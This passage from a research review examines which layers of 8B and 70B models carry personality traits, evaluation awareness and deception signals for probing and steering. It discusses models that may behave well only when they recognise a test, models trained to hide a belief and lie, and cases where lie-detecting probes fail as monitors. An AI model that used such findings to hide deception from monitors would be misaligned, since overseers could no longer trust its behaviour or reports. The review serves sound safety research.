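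Vectors made from 160 training examples, 20% of the total, gave almost the same results as vectors made from all of them, so random error in the vectors is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.47 and 0.36. But all the vectors were tested on the same questions, so this check can't show how much the best layer would change with different questions.

Results from similar models suggest that it could move by several layers. The seven layers that *How Far Can You Steer?* chose for Llama 3.1 8B average 13.4. At the same relative depth, the layer in a 70B model would be about 34, which is five layers from the measured 29 instead of eight.

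The best layer also varies from question to question. *Where to Steer* (2026) compared one fixed layer with the best layer for each input. On average, the two were 3.8 layers apart in Llama 2 7B Chat (0.12 of its depth) and 6.5 layers apart in the 40-layer Qwen 1.5 14B Chat (0.16 of its depth). These distances are about as large as the gap of 0.11 between the Llama 3 models. An average over many questions is much steadier than the result for a single question, but it summarises a wide range of best layers.

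All of these layers were identified using multiple-choice tests. Hao and colleagues also wrote 540 questions that were more realistic, some of them open-ended, but the same kind of steering made no obvious difference to either model's answers.

### What probes have shown at each size

No published study appears to have trained probes for these traits at every layer of both an 8B and a 70B model, though separate studies have run layer sweeps at each size. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* covers the Big Five in Llama 3.3 70B but has no smaller model for comparison.

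Harada and Hamada compared model sizes, but only up to 8B. They ran their questionnaire probes on a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. Within each family, the two models' accuracy curves were very similar when plotted against relative depth. They suggest that recognising which trait a statement concerns depends mostly on common vocabulary and evaluative language, which small models also learn well.

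The similar curves might seem to show that traits stay at the same relative depth as models grow. But the models in each pair don't differ enough in depth to test this:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Layer at depth 0.2, smaller and larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3B, 28 layers | 8B, 32 layers | 5.6 and 6.4 |
| Gemma | 2B, 18 layers | 7B, 28 layers | 3.6 and 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B, 36 layers | 7B, 28 layers | 7.2 and 5.6 |

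If the plateau always began at layer 6, its relative depth would be 0.21 in the smaller Llama model and 0.19 in the larger one. That difference would be invisible on a plot, especially with only 60 statements. The Gemma pair is more informative, since the depths would be 0.33 and 0.21, but the two curves would still differ by only a couple of layers. In the Qwen pair, the smaller model has more layers. From 32 to 80 layers, by contrast, a plateau that stayed at layer 6 would move from 0.19 to 0.08.

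### Layers used in other 70B studies

Many papers on 70B models name a layer, but not all compared it with other layers. Lu and colleagues mapped their 275 roles at the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, apparently by convention. The choice probably mattered little for finding their main result, the Assistant Axis, which is the direction from the average of the role-play characters to the default assistant. At every layer of all three models they studied, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.60 with the direction along which the roles varied most.

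They chose the layers for a second experiment by measurement. It tested activation capping, which stops a model from drifting too far from its default character. At each chosen layer, the method changes the activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a minimum value. If the activation's position along the axis is 2 and the minimum is 5, the method adds 3 units of $v$. If the position is 6, it changes nothing.

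Lu and colleagues tried capping blocks of 8, 16 and 24 neighbouring layers in Llama, centred at different depths. Capping layers 56 to 71 gave the best compromise between safety and ability. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get round the model's safety training, without lowering the model's combined score on four tests of ability. In Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, the best block was layers 46 to 53.

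The block is centred at a relative depth of 0.79 in Llama and 0.77 in Qwen. If it were centred on the same layer number in Llama as in Qwen, its relative depth in Llama would be 0.62. This supports comparing the two models by relative depth, although they come from different families and the blocks tested in Llama were four layers apart.

Both blocks lie much deeper than the best layers for steering in Llama 3. But capping has a different aim from steering, since it leaves most activations alone and the researchers wanted to preserve the model's abilities. A late block may be best for capping partly because it disturbs other processing less. The choice of layers 56 to 71 is therefore not evidence that the default character is easiest to read there.

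In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) chose their layer in a third way. They pushed models off topic, for example by adding a direction related to body positions while the model explained probability. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It did this successfully in 3.8% of replies, while each of four smaller models did so in less than 1%.

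The directions came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret. The autoencoder for the 70B model had learned its features at layer 50, a depth of 0.63, but the researchers added the directions at layer 33, a depth of 0.41, because this gave better results and clearer self-corrections. They acknowledge that choosing a layer for its favourable outcome could introduce bias. The choice of layer 33 has some experimental support, but it didn't come from a full sweep, and the researchers based it on how often the model recovered rather than how well steering worked.

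The layer choice also complicates McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of model sizes. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19, a depth of 0.59, which left 13 layers after the steering, compared with 47 in the 70B model. They suggest that steering earlier gives a model more opportunity to correct the effect, so some of the larger model's advantage could come from where they steered.

| Study | Purpose | Layer of 80 | Relative depth | How the layer was chosen |
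|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Steering an average of several traits | 29 | 0.36 | Measured at every layer, at one strength |
| Ali and colleagues | Steering refusal in Llama 2 | About 32 | About 0.4 | Measured at every layer |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Pushing the model off topic | 33 | 0.41 | Picked after seeing better results than at layer 50 |
| Lu and colleagues | Mapping roles | 40 | 0.50 | Assumed |
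| Lu and colleagues | Capping drift from the assistant | 56 to 71 | 0.70 to 0.89 | Measured in blocks of layers |

The first three rows, which all concern adding a vector at a single layer, agree fairly well. They suggest that this works best somewhat before the middle of a 70B Llama model. They don't show which layer to use for reading traits, for which researchers have used depths from 0.28, in one deception probe, to the middle-to-late layers reported for the Big Five.

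### Is relative depth a fair yardstick?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether a deeper model does the same work in smaller steps by predicting one model's activations from another's. They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f$ from the smaller model to the larger one and measured its relative error:

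$$\frac{\lVert h_{14B} - f(h_{1.5B}) \rVert}{\lVert h_{14B} \rVert}$$

Layers at the same relative depth generally matched best. If the match were exact, layer 14 of the 28-layer model would match layer 24 of the 48-layer model. If the larger model did the same work as the smaller one in its first 28 layers and something new in the other 20, layer 14 would match layer 14, and the last 20 layers would be hard to predict. The researchers conclude that the deeper model is more likely a stretched version of the shallower one.

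This is good evidence for relative depth in general, but weak evidence about any particular trait. Agreeableness could account for a tiny part of an activation, and a map could predict the rest almost perfectly even if that part were at a different relative depth in the other model. Csordás and colleagues chose Qwen because of memory limits, so there is no such map between the 8B and 70B Llama models.

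The researchers did study Llama 3.1 70B on its own, mostly with school mathematics problems, and found a sharp change near the middle of the model. In the first half, each layer made a fairly large contribution relative to the residual stream. The contributions then dropped and stayed small until the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half while processing earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens. Those layers still mattered for the token the model was about to produce, so they seem mainly to refine the next prediction.

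Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar boundary in a smaller test. Erasing the information at single tokens of an arithmetic problem affected the answer until about the middle of the model, and hardly at all after that. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) repeated several of these measurements across model sizes and found that the boundary stayed at a similar relative depth, although one pair of measures placed it slightly later in larger models.

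The best steering layer in each Llama 3 model comes before this boundary. Layer 15 is just before the middle of the 8B model, and layer 29 is 11 layers before the middle of the 70B model. This makes sense if a steering vector has to be added while the model is still combining information, but it doesn't explain why the best layer is so much further from the boundary in the larger model.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems need more layers, using mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and questions that required more and more steps of reasoning. The model didn't rely on deeper layers for the harder ones. This makes it doubtful that each step of reasoning takes a fixed number of layers, which would have been one reason to expect a trait to stay at the same layer number in models of different sizes.

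Relative depth may better predict where a model uses information than where a probe can read it. *Evolution of LLM Stages* (Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues) compared fact recall in models of different sizes. Causal tracing, which tests how much each layer contributes to an answer, located the stored facts at nearly the same relative depth regardless of model size. Blocking attention from the subject of a sentence to its last token did the most damage between 40% and 70% of the way through the models.

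Their probes, by contrast, could find the answer in the early layers of larger models, but only after about the halfway point in smaller ones. The models used the information seven to nine layers after a probe could first read it. Gandikota and colleagues warn that the probes might be responding to some other difference between the examples, and that the study covered few datasets and models. The result is still a reason not to treat 0.47 and 0.36 as estimates of where probes would work best.

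Broader probe studies disagree on whether the peak's relative depth changes with model size. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) found the peak at a similar relative depth in most of its 16 models, whereas *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that it moved from the last layers to much earlier ones in two families. Relative depth therefore seems a reasonable default for comparing models, but each trait needs to be tested separately.

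### Three predictions for a 70B model

A researcher who knows that layer 15 is best in an 8B model has at least three ways to predict the best layer in a 70B model.

If the work behind a trait takes a fixed number of layers, the answer is still layer 15.

If the larger model stretches everything evenly, the answer is between layers 37 and 38.

A third possibility is that only the middle stretches. Both models might need a few layers at the start to combine tokens into words and phrases, and a few at the end to settle on the next token. All the extra layers would then go in between. With $s$ fixed layers at the start and $f$ at the end, a layer $\ell$ in the middle of the 8B model corresponds to

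$$\ell' = s + (\ell - s)\,\frac{80 - s - f}{32 - s - f}$$

If $s$ and $f$ are both 4, each middle layer of the 8B model becomes three layers in the 70B model, and layer 15 becomes 4 + 11 × 3 = 37. This is almost the same as even stretching, because layer 15 is so close to the centre. The predictions differ more towards the ends:

| Layer in the 8B model | Same layer number | Same proportion | Stretched middle, $s = f = 4$ |
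|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 37.5 | 37 |
| 28 | 28 | 70 | 76 |

The measured layer, 29, matches none of the three predictions. It is strong evidence against the same layer number, at least for steering, because the measured peak would have to be off by 14 layers. The choice between the other two is much less clear. A stretched middle with ten fixed layers at the start and four at the end predicts layer 28, but this close fit means very little because two numbers were adjusted to match one measurement. Stretching all the layers evenly also remains possible, because the fixed strength and the averaging could plausibly have moved the peak by several layers.

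Other steering results don't follow a single rule. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) searched for the best layer at which to steer models to write analogies. In the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5, it was layer 18 of 28 at 7B and layer 25 of 64 at 32B. As in Llama 3, the larger model's best layer had a higher number but a lower relative depth (0.39, compared with 0.64 at 7B). In the base version of the 32B model, however, the best layer was 45, a relative depth of 0.70. Instruction training or noise in the search can therefore move the best layer by 20 layers at the same model size.

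An early layer would separate the predictions better. Harada and Hamada's probes levelled off at about layer 6 in Llama 3 8B, and the three rules predict the same levelling off at layer 6, 15 or 10 of the 70B model. The personality study of Llama 3.3 70B found that trait directions taken from different tokens already agreed at layer 18, which is compatible with all three rules because it is later than every predicted layer.

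Layers in models of different sizes may also not match one to one. In an informal comparison, an experimenter used short texts to train probes in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B to detect how two things were related, such as whether an animal would eat a certain food. In the 3B model, which has 28 layers, accuracy peaked once, at layers 8 to 12. In the 70B model, it peaked at layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33.

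The 70B model's first peak is only about four layers later than the 3B model's, as expected if the computation took a nearly fixed number of layers. Its second peak is at a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.41, close to the 3B model's 0.29 to 0.43. Qwen 2.5 72B, which also has 80 layers, showed the same double peak, but DeepSeek V2.5, which has a different design, did not. The peaks were clearest in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and less distinct in the residual stream, which most trait probes measure.

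## What do comparisons across many model sizes show?

A difference between two models could be a trend with size or a quirk of either one, so several researchers have run probes on families of models, from less than a billion parameters to about a trillion. These studies can show whether the signal for a trait gets stronger as models grow, and whether it moves to a different depth. Either change can happen without the other. For example, a probe's best AUROC might rise from 0.70 to 0.90 while the layer where it peaks stays in the middle of the model.

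Probes detect instructed lying better in more capable models, though general ability seems to matter more than the number of parameters. The evidence that the layer carrying a signal changes with model size is much weaker, and nearly all of it concerns one disposition, evaluation awareness.

### A power law for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an internal signal of whether a prompt looks like a test or ordinary use. Safety researchers worry about it because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found this signal in Llama 3.3 70B using linear probes. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues, applied the same method to 15 instruct models with 0.27B to 70B parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and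 GPT-OSS families.

The method starts from 203 short questions, each with two opposite answers. One asks whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, and the answers are "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The difference in means between the two kinds of answer gives a direction at every layer. The researchers then projected 400 other prompts onto that direction, half of them typical of tests and half of ordinary use, and calculated the AUROC. For each model they reported the layer with the largest distance from guessing:

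$$d_\ell = |\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5|$$

The distance of a probe's AUROC from 0.5 is 0 if the probe performs at chance and 0.5 if it separates the prompts perfectly. A probe that ranks the prompts in the wrong order can score as high as one that ranks them correctly, since AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 both give a distance of 0.3.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that the best distance grows with the number of parameters $N$ as a power law, $d = aN^b$, and that the best layer is usually in the early-to-middle part of the model. They don't give a value for $b$, and the power law can't hold indefinitely, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. If the distance were 0.15 for a 1B model and 0.30 for a 70B model, for example, the power law would reach that limit at about 1,600B parameters.

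Picking the best layer also slightly favours models with more layers. With 200 prompts of each kind and no signal, the best distance would average about 0.06 over 20 independent layers and 0.08 over 80. When Acharya and colleagues stopped giving deeper models extra layers to choose from, and also changed how they trained the probes, the scores changed by at most 0.021. An effect this small could make a trend steeper but is unlikely to create one.

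The choice of models matters more. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because the smaller Qwen models showed unusually strong awareness, and they suspected that the models had seen test material in training. Their appendix shows that the Qwen scores don't rise with size and that the best layers tend to come late. The law holds across the other four families, but Qwen contradicts it, so it is much less general than the main analysis suggests.

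The researchers also tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS 20B, and the default gave a substantially higher peak than the other two. They reasonably used each developer's default in the main analysis. But if formatting alone can change a model's score this much, some of the differences between models may come from how well the prompts suit them.

Gemma 3 27B also broke the pattern for depth. Unlike the smaller Gemma models, it peaked at layer 3 of 62, a relative depth of 0.05. The researchers suggest that safety training may have suppressed the signal in later layers, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

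### Does the peak move towards the early layers?

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, by Archit Manek, used the same 203 pairs and the same 400 prompts on 11 models, this time including Qwen. The paper gives relative depths, and the layer numbers below follow from them, to the nearest layer:

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of the peak | Layer |
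|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 8 of 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 27 of 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 35 of 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 16 of 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 1 of 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 2 of 64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 23 of 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 41 of 42 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 14 of 46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 6 of 16 |
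| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 12 of 28 |

No single power law fits these scores. As the models get larger, the scores rise, fall and partly recover in Qwen but fall steadily in Gemma, and a 1B model has the best score overall. Manek argues that the earlier study missed this because it covered only one or two sizes in a typical family, but Chaudhary and colleagues list five sizes for Gemma 3. The two papers also measure the peak differently, since Manek takes the highest AUROC and gives no credit to a layer that ranks the prompts backwards. Still, the new scores show that the size effect depends heavily on which models a researcher includes.

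Manek also tested directly whether the Qwen models had memorised the test questions. Given the first 60% of a question, they reproduced the rest no better than the other families did. The test questions were also harder for them to predict than similar questions from the same collection, whereas memorised questions should be easier. These checks rule out simple memorisation, though Qwen's training data may still have included a lot of text about AI evaluations.

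Manek's main claim is that the peak moves from late layers in small models to early layers in large ones, in both Qwen and Gemma. The 0.5B Qwen model doesn't fit this pattern, because it peaks a third of the way through its layers. The rank correlation between size and depth over the six Qwen models is −0.54, and six depths in random order would give a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. In Gemma, the claim depends on the 27B model, whose best AUROC is only 0.586. With 400 prompts, the best of 46 independent layers would reach about 0.56 even if none contained any signal, so the position of that peak is very weak evidence.

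The very early peaks in the two largest Qwen models are probably real, at least as measurements. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5 32B peaks at layer 2. But because both studies used the same pairs and prompts, the agreement doesn't show that the model recognises tests at that layer.

### A peak before any processing

Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between tests and ordinary use more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, and so make it readable earlier. The result for Qwen 2.5 14B can't support that explanation, because its best layer is layer 1. Manek counted layers from 1 and read each vector as it entered a layer. The vector entering layer 1 hasn't passed through any attention or MLP, so it is just the token's entry in the embedding table and contains no information about the rest of the prompt.

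For a prompt of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the probe's score at that point is

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(w_t)\cdot v$$

where $e(w_t)$ is the token's table entry and $v$ is the probe's direction. This is a bag-of-words classifier, and it reached an AUROC of 0.754 before the model had done any processing.

Manek built the direction $v$ from the vectors of the answer tokens, such as A or B, and at this point in the model the vector for the letter A is the same in every question. If all 203 pairs end in one of two letters, the difference in means can only point from one letter's vector to the other's. (It can't be zero, because 203 is odd.) That direction has nothing to do with being tested. It presumably separates the prompts because test questions and everyday requests use different words, so even an unrelated direction can rank them differently.

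Qwen 2.5 32B peaks one layer later, after only one layer of processing, so the same explanation is likely. The apparent jump from one end of the model to the other could then come from a small change in the relative heights of two bumps. If a sweep has one bump at the start, from vocabulary, and another near the end, from something the model has computed, the peak will switch ends as soon as one becomes slightly higher than the other. A bag-of-words baseline and a set of random directions at every layer would settle whether this is right, but neither of the two studies includes them.

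Scores often differ so little between layers that the best layer could be at almost any depth. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested ten depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B for three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment. In each model, a layer chosen in advance, at a relative depth of about 0.44, scored on average within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer.

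A peak in the middle or late layers can also come from surface cues. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained ordinary evaluation-awareness probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using benchmark questions and everyday chat prompts of matched length. Another language model then rewrote everyday requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple-choice questions. At layer 24, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test items. The results were nearly the same at layers 8, 16, 30 and 31, so the probe was detecting the prompt's format over most of the model's depth.

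Rewriting the everyday requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, which suggests that the rigid template was the cue. When Devbunova trained a new probe on data in which both tests and everyday requests came in both formats, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and identified all the conversational test items. This is encouraging, but the new probe was trained and tested on examples from the same four datasets, so it could have learned to recognise the datasets themselves.

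### Evaluation awareness in newer models

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six more recent models of 7B to 49B parameters. They built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task but framed it differently, such as talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They tested it on real user requests and on questions from an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 and did better than random directions.

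Five of the six models peaked at middle to late depths, including Qwen3 32B, which has as many layers as the Qwen 2.5 model that peaked at layer 2. Different prompts, a different token position or a newer model could each explain this difference. But if peaks generally moved towards the first layers in models of this size, Qwen3 32B should have shown that too.

The sixth, Nemotron 49B, seems to fit the idea of an early peak in large models only when it is read at the last token of the prompt. There, its AUROC was about 0.8 in the first few layers and close to chance in all the others. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all the prompt's tokens, the middle layers also separated the prompts, so the signal was still present in those layers.

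They also compared the probe's scores with the models' replies. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for signs that the replying model thought it was being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. Across all layers and models, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the reply's score stayed below 0.19. A strong probe signal in a larger model is therefore a poor basis for forecasting deceptive behaviour, although Chaudhary and colleagues propose using their power law for such forecasts.

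Manek found a similar mismatch by asking the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. Llama 3.2 1B had the best probe score of the 11 models but was right on only 51% of the prompts for which it gave a usable answer. Gemma 2 2B, with a probe AUROC of 0.756, was right on 77%.

### Detecting lies from 2B to a trillion parameters

Deception probes give better evidence of a size effect. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (2026) compared 12 models and found that AUROC rose by about 5% for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, going from 8B to 70B would add a little under 5%, which is small compared with the differences between deception datasets. The best layer varied between models and tasks, so the paper combines probes from several layers. This makes the detector more reliable, but the gain with size then doesn't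 show whether the signal moves to different layers in larger models.

In the largest comparison, *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally, then asked them again under system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. The test used 64 prompts of each kind and about 5,000 answers.

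They compared four detectors:

- A probe that follows the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reading the model's answer at one layer. The paper calls it the Apollo probe.
- A new probe that asks the model whether it lied and reads the activation at its yes or no, whatever the model says.
- A classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions.
- Another language model that reads the whole transcript, including any written reasoning.

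All four detected lies better in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The measure of capability was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results on many tests, and a model's score often doesn't match its size. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B both score 14, while Qwen3.5 4B scores 27.

Thirteen of the models are dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token, and have both a stated size and a score on the capability index. Across these 13, the Apollo probe's accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.71 with the index score and 0.31 with the number of parameters. With so few models, the true correlation with size could easily be zero, and the gap between the two correlations is uncertain. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy rises from 0.64 at 4B to 0.74 at 8B and 0.87 at 14B, then drops to 0.74 at 32B.

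Newer models tend to score higher on the index than older ones of the same size, so a trend with capability may partly reflect newer training methods. The detector that reads the transcript also has an advantage with newer models, because many of them write out their reasoning. It scored 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't, and above 0.9 on most of the reasoning models.

The study can't show whether the signal moves to different layers as models get larger. Cooney and colleagues chose a layer for each model using separate validation data, but the table of results for individual models lists scores but not the chosen layers.

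Smaller comparisons show no steady rise with model size. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover measured how well a difference in means separated honest answers from lies the model chose to tell. AUROC was 0.84 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.97 in the 12B model, and 0.92 in both the 27B model and Llama 3.3 70B. Kumar tested the Gemma 3 family from 1B to 27B because deception probes often score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks, but their scores fall sharply when the data changes. On an easy benchmark, probes score close to the maximum even with a small model, so a real size effect would not show up.

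### Models trained to lie

In the trivia test, the models lied because a prompt told them to. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something, using Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only the replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief, so that a denial counted as a lie.

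Both probes did much worse on these models. The figures below are medians, and balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers:

| | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

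The Apollo probe's AUROC falls much less than its accuracy. The probe still scores many lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chats no longer separates the two, which is a serious failure in a monitor.

When the researchers prompted an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe's accuracy was also about 0.5, so it evidently fails on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The other probe reached 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training weakens that probe.

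All the trained models have 27B parameters, so these results can't show whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as models get larger. A probe that works well when a large model is told to lie may do little better than guessing when a model of the same size has learned to lie in training, so the trend on prompted lies may not extend to trained lies.

The same paper also corrects the detection rates that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for Llama 3.3 70B. Their released code set the cut-off using the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges a whole response by its average token score. After correcting this, Cooney and colleagues found that the probe caught 73% of lies on the role-play dataset, down from 96%.

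### Which traits get clearer with size?

Another candidate is a model's knowledge of which facts it knows. Tamoyan and colleagues probed for this in Pythia models of 70M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. The probes improved on the baseline by more in the larger models, especially on new examples. Pythia suits this question well because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. But Tamoyan and colleagues used each model's own predictions to label facts as known or unknown, so the probing task differs somewhat between sizes.

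Harada and Hamada found no such effect for the Big Five between 2B and 8B, but their questionnaire was so small that it could have revealed only a large one. Hao and colleagues' steering comparison for power-seeking doesn't measure how readable the trait is at either model size.

The evidence for an effect of model size is therefore strongest for instructed lying, with clearly weaker evidence for factual self-awareness, which ranks second. For evaluation awareness, the direction of the effect depends on the model family and perhaps on the wording of the prompts. No trait has good evidence of a change in layer depth across more than two model sizes.

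### From dense models to mixtures of experts

Most of the layer studies use dense models from 2024, whereas many of the largest open models of 2026 are mixtures of experts. In such a model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, for example, has 122 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion for each token.

A mixture-of-experts model has a total parameter count and a smaller count of parameters used per token, and it isn't obvious which belongs on a plot of signal strength against size. Chaudhary and colleagues give this as a reason their trend may not extend to frontier models. It already affects their own data, because GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture of experts they plot at 20 billion parameters, uses fewer than 4 billion per token.

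Probes work on these models in the same way, since experts also write to a residual stream. The scores from Cooney and colleagues allow a rough comparison of dense models with mixtures of experts from the same family and of similar total size:

| Family | Dense model | Apollo probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Mixture of experts | Apollo probe | "Did you lie?" probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 32B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 30B, 3B active | 0.86 | 0.82 |
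| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 35B, 3B active | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.6 | 27B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 35B, 3B active | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 26B, 4B active | 0.91 | 0.77 |

On average, probes detect lies about as well in mixture-of-experts models as in dense models of the same total size, at least when the models are instructed to lie. This holds even though the mixture-of-experts models use roughly a tenth as many parameters per token. However, four pairs are too few to establish a rule, and probe scores vary a lot between model families for other reasons.

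Studies of dense models are a weaker guide to depth in the largest mixture-of-experts models, which gain most of their parameters from extra experts rather than extra layers. DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters but only 61 layers, while Llama 3 70B has 80. If the best layer depends on the number of layers, comparing the 8B and 70B Llama models may still help predict it in DeepSeek V3.2, but if it depends on capability, these studies provide little evidence, because the 70B model in most of them scores lower on the index than Qwen3.5 4B.

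## Are dispositions stored in the layers where probes find them?

Nobody has shown that dispositions are stored in the layers where probes find them. A lasting disposition has to be in the weights, but a probe reads activations, and a layer's activations can contain a signal that the layer's own weights did not produce. Researchers can install some dispositions by training a single layer, and the layer that works best varies from about a tenth of the way up the model to about halfway. No published study appears to have mapped where a trait is stored in a model that acquired it through ordinary training.

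### A signal written at layer 10 and read at layer 25

Suppose extra training makes a 32-layer model polite by changing only the MLP weights of layer 10. When a reply is going to be polite, that layer now adds $3v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is a unit vector. If layers 11 to 25 add nothing along $v$ on average, then at layer 25 the activations for polite replies are still 3 units further along $v$ than the others.

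A probe could even do better at layer 25 than at layer 10. If unrelated influences give the scores a standard deviation of 4 at layer 10, and later layers cancel enough of them to reduce it to 1, the probe's AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.98. A layer sweep would then peak at layer 25, although training never changed that layer's weights. Restoring layer 10's original weights would remove the signal from both layers.

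Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They built vectors for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, by comparing replies under opposite system prompts. In the residual stream, a persona's direction changed gradually through the early layers. It turned sharply when the attention part of one layer added its output (layer 14 in Llama, layer 20 in Qwen), then stayed stable to the last layer. When they steered the output of one attention or MLP part at a time, only steering the attention part at that layer strengthened the persona substantially, and three of its attention heads produced most of the effect.

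So a probe could probably read the persona from layer 14 of Llama through the last layer, even though one layer contributed most of the signal. That doesn't show that layer 14 stores the persona, because the system prompt described it and the three heads may only copy that description to the tokens of the reply. Izawa and colleagues also intervened only on activations, not on the weights.

Later layers can also change a signal as they carry it forward. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's reasoning when added at a single layer. The change from adding a vector at an early layer spread out as it passed through later layers, and became nearly perpendicular to the vectors that worked there. So a probe at layer 25 may also be reading an effect of what layer 10 wrote, in a direction that layer 10 did not use.

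### What happened when researchers edited facts

The best-known evidence against inferring where something is stored from a signal in the activations comes from older work on facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts, such as which country a city is in. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete all of them correctly.

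The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then copies in activations from a noise-free run at a few neighbouring layers. The more the right answer's probability recovers, the more information about the fact those activations contain. They then used the editing method ROME, which changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing had found where a fact was stored, editing should have worked best there.

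At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

Those percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

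They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, a successful edit shows where a fact can be stored, which may not be where the model stored it before the edit.

This was a small model by today's standards, and a trait affects many kinds of reply, unlike a fact, which has one right answer. Later work on traits hasn't compared each layer's probe score with the effect of editing that layer's weights. Steering often works best at different layers from probing, but it can't replace that test because it, too, works on activations rather than weights.

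### Trait directions form early in training

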